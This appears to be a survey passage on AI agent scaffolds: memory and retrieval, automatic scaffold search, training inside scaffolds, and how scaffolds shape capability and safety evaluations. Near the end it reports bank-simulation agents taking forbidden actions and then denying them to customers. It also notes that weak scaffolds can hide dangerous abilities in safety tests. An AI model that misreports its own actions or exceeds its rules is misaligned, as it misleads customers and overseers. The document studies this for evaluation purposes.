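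DeepSeek's model already scored higher than both trained models without any lessons, so its final lead is weak evidence for the method. Between models of equal size, training produced much larger gains. ReTool added 37.4 and 26.2 points to Qwen2.5-32B, while written lessons added 4.4 and 5.9 to Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models belong to different generations, but they started from similar scores, and the difference in gains is too large for the change of generation to explain.

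The comparison still makes sense for a buyer, who may be able to rent a very large model but not to train one. Cai and colleagues estimate a running cost of $0.02 per problem for DeepSeek with the lessons and $0.005 for the small trained model. At those prices, the $10,000 spent on training is recovered after about 665,000 problems. The $0.005 figure assumes that four rented processors are always busy. They cost $48 a day even when idle, which is enough to solve 2,400 problems with DeepSeek's service.

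Training can also damage other skills. ReTool's mathematics training lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on WebWalkerQA from 31.9% to 18.3%. A store of lessons leaves the model unchanged, and the user can swap in a different store for another task.

Cai and colleagues suspect that a model must be fairly capable to benefit from their method, because the lessons lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on a set of web questions from 27.5% to 25.5%. But the set has only 51 questions, so this drop is a difference of one question, as is DeepSeek's gain from 66.7% to 68.6%.

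### Whole examples instead of lessons

A scaffold can also store complete records of earlier runs and put the most relevant ones in the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of retrieval with more elaborate memory systems and with fine-tuning. The table gives success rates for Qwen 2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

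| Approach | Weights changed? | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | No | 29.9 |
| Mem0 (elaborate memory) | No | 33.6 |
| A-MEM (elaborate memory) | No | 34.7 |
| Reflexion (written reflections on past attempts) | No | 42.7 |
| Simple retrieval of whole runs | No | 83.6 |
| Earlier fine-tuned systems | Yes | 66.4 to 85.1 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning by Ferraz and colleagues | Yes | 94.1 |

Simple retrieval beat the elaborate memories by more than 40 points and matched most of the earlier fine-tuned systems. Most of the other figures come from different papers with different set-ups, and Ferraz and colleagues treat the table as a qualitative comparison. Their retrieval store also had an unusual advantage because it held runs by a scripted expert that solves 89.6% of these tasks. Someone setting up an agent for a new job rarely has thousands of expert runs. Anyone who does could also use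 them for fine-tuning, which scored 10.5 points higher.

The test tasks were of the same six types as the stored tasks, which favours both methods. This fits the earlier finding that ReAct's success in ALFWorld depended on worked examples that closely resembled the task. To make the test harder, Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned models on some types of task and tested them on others, such as heating an object after learning only to clean one. Fine-tuning alone tends to generalise poorly to new types of task, and retrieval can help by supplying a few examples of the new type. Fine-tuning the model with retrieved runs already in its prompt worked best, because the model learned to use examples as well as to do the tasks. Models trained this way often coped with imperfect examples and sometimes benefited from records of their own failures.

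### Training the scaffold

ExpHarness turns earlier runs into short entries, "skills" from successes and "lessons" from failures, and links similar entries in a graph. A small trained helper selects entries for the main model's prompt. For each new task, the helper chooses two settings from 0 to 100. The first controls how far the search spreads from the entries most similar to the task into the entries linked to them. The second controls how much the final choice depends on an entry's track record instead of its similarity to the task.

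During training, the main model attempts each task with and without the retrieved entries. The reward is:

*r* = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) + *η* × *s*₁

Here *s*₁ is the score with the entries, *s*₀ is the score without them, and *η* sets the weight given to plain success. Reinforcement learning uses this reward to update the helper's weights, and the scaffold uses it to update the track record of every retrieved entry. The helper's weights and the track records stay fixed during the final test.

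Feng and colleagues tested ExpHarness on ALFWorld and on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. With Qwen3-32B, it raised the average success rate from 25.1% without memory to 53.4%, compared with 44.0% for S3, a competing system that also trains a helper to search. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, ExpHarness raised the average from 38.3% to 62.3%, compared with 55.3% for S3. Mem0 did worse than no memory with both models, at 19.5% and 36.9%. This is firmer evidence against Mem0 than the ALFWorld table because all these figures come from one study.

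It is unclear how much of the gain comes from training the helper, because Feng and colleagues did not test the same system with its two settings fixed at sensible values. They did remove the links, the track records and other parts of the retrieval system, and performance fell each time.

They also moved the trained helper and the graph to other main models. Moving both usually worked better than moving only one, but training from scratch for the new model was generally better. When they moved the system from a larger model to a smaller one, they did not report the smaller model's score without memory alongside the results, so readers can't tell from the comparison whether the transferred system helped.

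ExpHarness involves training, but people can use it without access to the main model's weights. Training-Free GRPO involves no training, yet it needs 100 problems with known answers and repeated practice on them, much as training does. The label "training-free" therefore doesn't show how much data or computation a method needs.

### Automatic search for a better scaffold

Programmers usually improve a scaffold by reading failed runs and changing the code, but a coding agent can also do this. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code reads a folder containing every scaffold tried so far, with its score and full logs, and writes new candidates. The system tests them, adds the results to the folder and repeats. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. On a text-classification task, the median candidate scored 50.0% when the agent could read the full logs and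 34.9% when it had scores and summaries instead.

A search can always find a scaffold that scores well on the tasks used in the search, so the scaffold needs to be tested on other tasks. Lee and colleagues' classification scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 69.6% for a prompt with 32 examples. Their scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2.0 scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, but they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. The scaffold they started from had already scored 74.7%.

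In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used separate tasks to search for a scaffold and to test it. They ran another search method on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, chose the best scaffold using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini was 63.2% both before and after the search. A test with 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few percentage points, but a large gain is unlikely.

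With five attempts per task and no test results to guide it, the search lowered average success from 68.2% to 67.4%. Letting the model try each task five times and select the answer it judged best raised average success to 72.3%.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It had nine models improve a minimal scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and tested the results on 448 new tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, raising the score from 29.7 to 46.3, just below the 47.5 for a set of human-designed scaffolds. About 13 points of the 16.6-point gain came from web-search tasks. The starting scaffold had only a command shell and a way to submit answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching and reading the web. On office tasks, the score rose by only 3.2 points. The benchmark tasks were also chosen because better scaffolds had already helped on them, so the gains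 are probably larger than they would be on ordinary work.

These two results are consistent if automatic search is good at adding something obvious that a scaffold lacks and less good at refining one that already works. A command shell is enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks but not for web research. Much is also missing when a model plays unfamiliar games. Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its own scaffold while playing 25 games with unstated rules, and it wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive screens. It scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it kept playing in the same scaffold. Each rewritten scaffold was for one game, so this is evidence of fast adaptation but not of a reusable design.

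Newer search methods may generalise better. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learned changes by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, using 300 runs from outside the test benchmarks. It reached 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest baseline. The difference is only five of the 89 tasks, but that is a large share of the nine the baseline failed.

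There is less evidence on whether a scaffold still helps when moved to another model. Lee and colleagues ran an automatic search for a scaffold that retrieves solved mathematics problems, chose one using GPT-OSS-20B, and tested it unchanged on four other models. All five models improved on 200 new problems, by 4.7 points on average. Ordinary keyword search over the same collection improved scores by 3.4 points, so the automatically found scaffold added only about 1.3 points more.

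Huang and colleagues also describe their scaffolds as transferable, but they ran a new search for each model instead of moving a finished scaffold. One search, for GLM-5.2, lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. A new search can be cheap, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 points for less than a dollar, not counting the cost of testing each candidate, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $500 per run.

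### Training inside a scaffold

A developer can also keep the scaffold fixed and train the model to work in it. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages between an unmodified scaffold and the model, then used GRPO to reward runs that fixed the bug. They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately in four scaffolds on 293 software tasks, and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified with the scaffold used to train it.

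| Scaffold | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 | 6.2 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the large gain in Codex came mostly from learning its unfamiliar tools. This is probably right, since the untrained model could already repair a third of the bugs when run in Qwen Code or Pi. Even after training, the model did worse in Codex than the untrained model did in Pi. Switching from Codex to Pi would have added 30 points without any training, though training the model and running it in Pi gave the best result.

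The pattern is similar but weaker in a larger model. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in three scaffolds. Success rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. The gain was again largest where the model started lowest, in OpenCode.

Fine-tuned models often do badly in scaffolds they weren't trained in, and training in several at once did little to solve this in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The study trained Qwen3-8B in four scaffolds. Two versions of the method raised average success in those scaffolds by 0.48 and 0.77 points, but neither brought a significant gain in a fifth. The choice of scaffold mattered far more, with average success ranging from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. The study may be a poor test of the idea, because the model solved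 so few tasks and learned from a fixed set of stored attempts.

### Which route to choose

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made the fairest comparison, giving scaffold changes and training the same starting model and matched budgets. It used small Qwen3.5 models on three kinds of task. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, changing only the scaffold matched the best result from changing only the weights, with far fewer attempts. In mathematics, changing the scaffold barely helped until a little training had improved the model. Alternating between the two beat either one alone by 7.7 to 24.4 points. The researchers used the test questions to choose the point at which each method performed best, which probably inflates all the scores, but the difference between the search and mathematics results is too large to come from that alone.

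A scaffold is usually the practical choice when the model is closed or there are only a few dozen scored examples. It also suits work that changes often, because a person can read and correct a lesson or rule the same day. Training makes more sense for a small model that does one stable job many thousands of times, if there are plenty of tasks whose answers a program can check. Changing the model usually means repeating the training, whereas a scaffold usually only needs to be rechecked.

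Trying another scaffold, adding any missing tools and putting a few relevant examples in the prompt takes only a day or so, so a developer should do this before training the model. If the model still fails when it has the right information, training is worthwhile, preferably in the scaffold that the finished product will use. A household robot might need rules in its scaffold for the family's habits, and also training if its small model can't work out what a vague request implies.

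## How do scaffolds affect tests of a model's abilities and conduct?

Elicitation means choosing a model's prompts, tools and scaffold to draw out what it can do. The result of any agent test depends on elicitation, because the score describes one model in one scaffold. A pass shows that the model can do the task with that scaffold, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model might pass with another.

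The scaffold matters most when developers test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model. A poor scaffold can make the model look safer than it is. A bare adapter hid most of one model's successful software repairs, and a similar fault in a safety test could hide a serious risk. Someone can also build a better scaffold after release, and the model may then, without new training, do things it failed to do in the test.

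### How much can better elicitation add?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put a number on this. They looked at improvements made after a model's main training, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and compared each one with the effect of training a bigger model:

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*

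*C* is the computation used to train the model, and *C*′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. Most of the improvements had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train.

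These figures are only loosely relevant to training-free scaffolds, because most of the improvements, including Toolformer, involved fine-tuning. The survey listed three kinds of scaffold but had enough data to estimate a gain for only one, an agent called LATS. Its gain was above 10 on a set of programming problems, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. The measure doesn't work for many agent tasks, since no amount of training lets a model without tools browse the web. Davidson and colleagues also relied on published results, and warn that researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their methods look best.

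Davidson and colleagues' advice to testers has held up better than their numbers. They recommend using the best scaffold available, treating the result as a lower bound, and leaving a safety buffer by taking precautions before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts. Davidson and colleagues also note that rules aimed at large training runs would not cover these improvements, because scaffolds cost so little to develop.

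Newer estimates compare success rates directly. Starace cites a 2025 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Some of that gap may reflect Anthropic's October 2024 update to the model. Starace's own GAIA study also found large gaps for some models.

### How METR chooses a scaffold

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a 50% chance of success.

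METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure in which testers first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run that scaffold on a larger test set, six times per task, and check whether the agent had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Because the two sets are separate, testers can't tune the scaffold to the test tasks.

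Each model therefore gets a scaffold that seems to suit it, though not always the same amount of tuning. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the rest. METR treated the study's results as lower bounds.

METR mostly uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions, and more times to rate the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated one. Some readers suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better because their makers had put so much work into them.

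In February, METR (2026) compared scaffolds on two models. To allow for chance, it repeatedly resampled the results and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The test may have been slightly unfair to the commercial products, which usually work with a person who checks in occasionally. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished its work by offering further help, although no user was present. A shortage of tokens was probably not the problem, because quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. The researcher used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better, but doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon, a limit that still allows for a large effect.

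Both models and the tasks are now old. By May 2026, METR was warning that its task set couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The choice of scaffold may affect results more on such tasks, because an agent has more chances to lose track of its work during a long run.

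### Do scaffolds agree on which model is better?

People also use agent tests to rank models, and changing the scaffold can reverse a ranking, as it did for Claude and GPT on Terminal-Bench. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well scaffolds agree, using 29,923 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their measure runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement):

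inter-scaffold reliability = (*M* + *T* ÷ *n*) ÷ (*M* + *T* ÷ *n* + *S* + *E* ÷ *n*)

Each capital letter stands for an amount of variance. *M* comes from lasting differences between models, *T* from models suiting particular tasks, *S* from models suiting particular scaffolds, and *E* from everything else, including chance. The number of tasks is *n*. As *n* grows, the formula approaches *M* ÷ (*M* + *S*), so agreement is low if the fit between model and scaffold matters more than the model's general quality.

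The estimates ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce published research. The Online Mind2Web interval is wide partly because the data cover only two scaffolds and 13 models.

A low figure can mean that the scaffolds behave very differently or that the models are close in ability. Two mature coding products would probably agree more than the leaderboard's mix of specialist and general-purpose scaffolds.

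Adding tasks does little to make a model ranking more reliable when the scaffold is the source of the error. On Online Mind2Web, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the ranking's reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding scaffolds would help more, because averaging over *k* times as many scaffolds divides *S* by *k*. By that formula, still assuming unlimited tasks, doubling the number of scaffolds would raise reliability from 0.153 to about 0.27, and using ten times as many would raise it to about 0.64.

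The same leaderboard is much better at ranking particular pairs of model and scaffold, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark. Readers can mostly trust the order if they plan to use one of the tested pairs, but not if they plan to put the model in a different scaffold.

### The case for disclosure

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that a score without a description of the scaffold isn't valid for comparing models. They want researchers to disclose how the scaffold builds the model's context, handles its tool calls and checks its output. Researchers comparing models would also have to follow one of two procedures:

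- use the same scaffold for every model, which gives a clear ranking that holds only for that scaffold
- test every model in several scaffolds, and report how much of the variation comes from the model, the scaffold and the pairing of the two

They support this with the stronger claim that on long tasks the scaffold often matters at least as much as the choice between leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that scaffold.

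That comparison makes the scaffold look more important than it usually is. The claim covers only models of similar ability, so differences between models are small by definition, and the 9.5 points come from one model and one pair of scaffolds. Liu and Han found much smaller differences between most production scaffolds. But even if the choice of scaffold usually matters little, readers can't tell whether a result is an exception unless the researchers disclose which scaffold they used.

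Disclosure would also help readers notice when a score comes mostly from the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, although these were the skills the benchmark was supposed to test. The scoring program checked the format of the records but did not compare them with the true ones, so invented records scored as well as correct ones.

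The researchers then left those decisions to the model and scored the records against the truth. Eight models' scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Neither change was enough on its own. A scaffold can therefore make a weak model look strong, as well as make a strong one look weak.

The number of scaffolds to test depends on what the result is for. A company launching an agent needs to test the exact model and scaffold it will run. For a general ranking of models, averaging over several scaffolds makes more sense. In a test for a dangerous ability, the best result matters most, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would look for the scaffold that worked best. Testers should then rerun the best-scoring scaffold on new tasks, since its score may be partly due to luck.

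### Safety scores and answer formats

Most safety benchmarks test a model directly, but many people use the model through a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the scores still hold in a scaffold. The study collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112 of them after exclusions. The questions tested social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and whether models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

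Each model answered with direct prompting and with three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, called multi-agent, the same model criticised its first answer and could then revise it. In the third, map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part in a separate call, and combined the answers. The table gives the percentage of safe answers with direct prompting, then the change in percentage points with each scaffold. Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy.

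| Model | Direct prompting (%) | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All models | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

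Map-reduce lowered scores the most, and much of the drop came from information lost between calls. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the calls that answered parts of a question almost never included the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on a set of 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the drop, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none of it.

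The answer format also affected scores when no such loss occurred. On matched questions, models resisted sycophancy 19.6 points more often when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from a list. On the bias questions, the difference was 4.8 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the written ones, so these gaps don't show that the models became safer.

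A scaffold that showed the whole question to every call made almost no difference when the format stayed the same. On multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. On questions that called for written answers, they gave 837 good answers with it and 843 without it.

Some individual changes were large even though the averages were small. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The multi-agent scaffold barely changed the overall average, but it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the text gave the answer. In a separate experiment, strong instructions to look for bias made models more likely to answer that the text didn't give the answer, even when it did. A critic that looks for bias may have had the same effect in the multi-agent scaffold.

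The ReAct result is also weaker evidence than it seems. The loop offered only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and only about a quarter of the runs used any of them. The other runs made a single model call, much like direct prompting. The study therefore can't show how a scaffold changes a model's conduct when the model has many tools and can do real harm with them. Gringras cites a study of 750 tasks for robots and other embodied agents in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

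### Following the rules in a simulated bank

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested actions instead of answers. Four models worked as customer-service agents in a simulated bank, where they could refund fees, transfer money and block cards. They had to follow a manual of forty sections, many of them adapted from European law. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five scaffolds, for 3,120 runs in total:

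- a pipeline that looked up the relevant facts in advance and asked the model for a list of actions and a message to the customer
- a ReAct-style tool loop with the whole manual in the prompt
- the same loop, but with the manual available only through search
- the loop with a long customer history added
- the loop with a reviewer, in which a second call to the same model approved or blocked each action and message

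A program checked the log of actions and messages. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden. The table gives the percentage of correct cases.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 91.7 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| Tool loop | 89.7 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
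| Manual by search | 82.1 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| Long history | 88.5 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Reviewer | 93.6 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| Spread (points) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

Qwen was the best of the four models with the reviewer and the worst when it had to search the manual. Its 11.5-point spread is too large to put down to chance, while the newer DeepSeek model showed no detectable effect. But this doesn't prove that the two models respond differently, and the test for such a difference was inconclusive (p = 0.07). The study therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the best scaffold for compliance depends on the model.

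Both studies found that most scaffolds differed little on average but differed more within some models. That agreement is useful because one study scored answers and the other scored actions. The banking results may not apply to the strongest models, since Huyut tested mid-sized open-weight ones with reasoning turned off. Most of the rules were so easy that the agents nearly always followed them, which left little room for scaffolds to differ.

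The reviewer helped most. It cut the share of cases with a forbidden action or message from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests, though it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. It didn't help with the rule that customers may withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. Agents handled 66.7% of those cases correctly with or without it, probably because the reviewer made the same mistakes as the agent in counting days. A few lines of code in the scaffold could do that calculation reliably.

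In 26% of the cases with a violation, the agent denied taking an action it had just taken. Typically, it processed a credit withdrawal after the deadline, then told the customer that it couldn't because the deadline had passed. Two language models identified these denials, and Huyut checked a sample by hand. The exact rate is uncertain, partly because the customer's scripted reply assumed that the agent had refused, which may have prompted the denial. A test that graded only the conversation would count these cases as correct refusals.

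Denials were most common in the pipeline, at 41% of violations. The pipeline had the model list its actions before writing its message to the customer. In several cases, the model corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. Asking for the calculation first might prevent some of these errors, but none of the five scaffolds did so.
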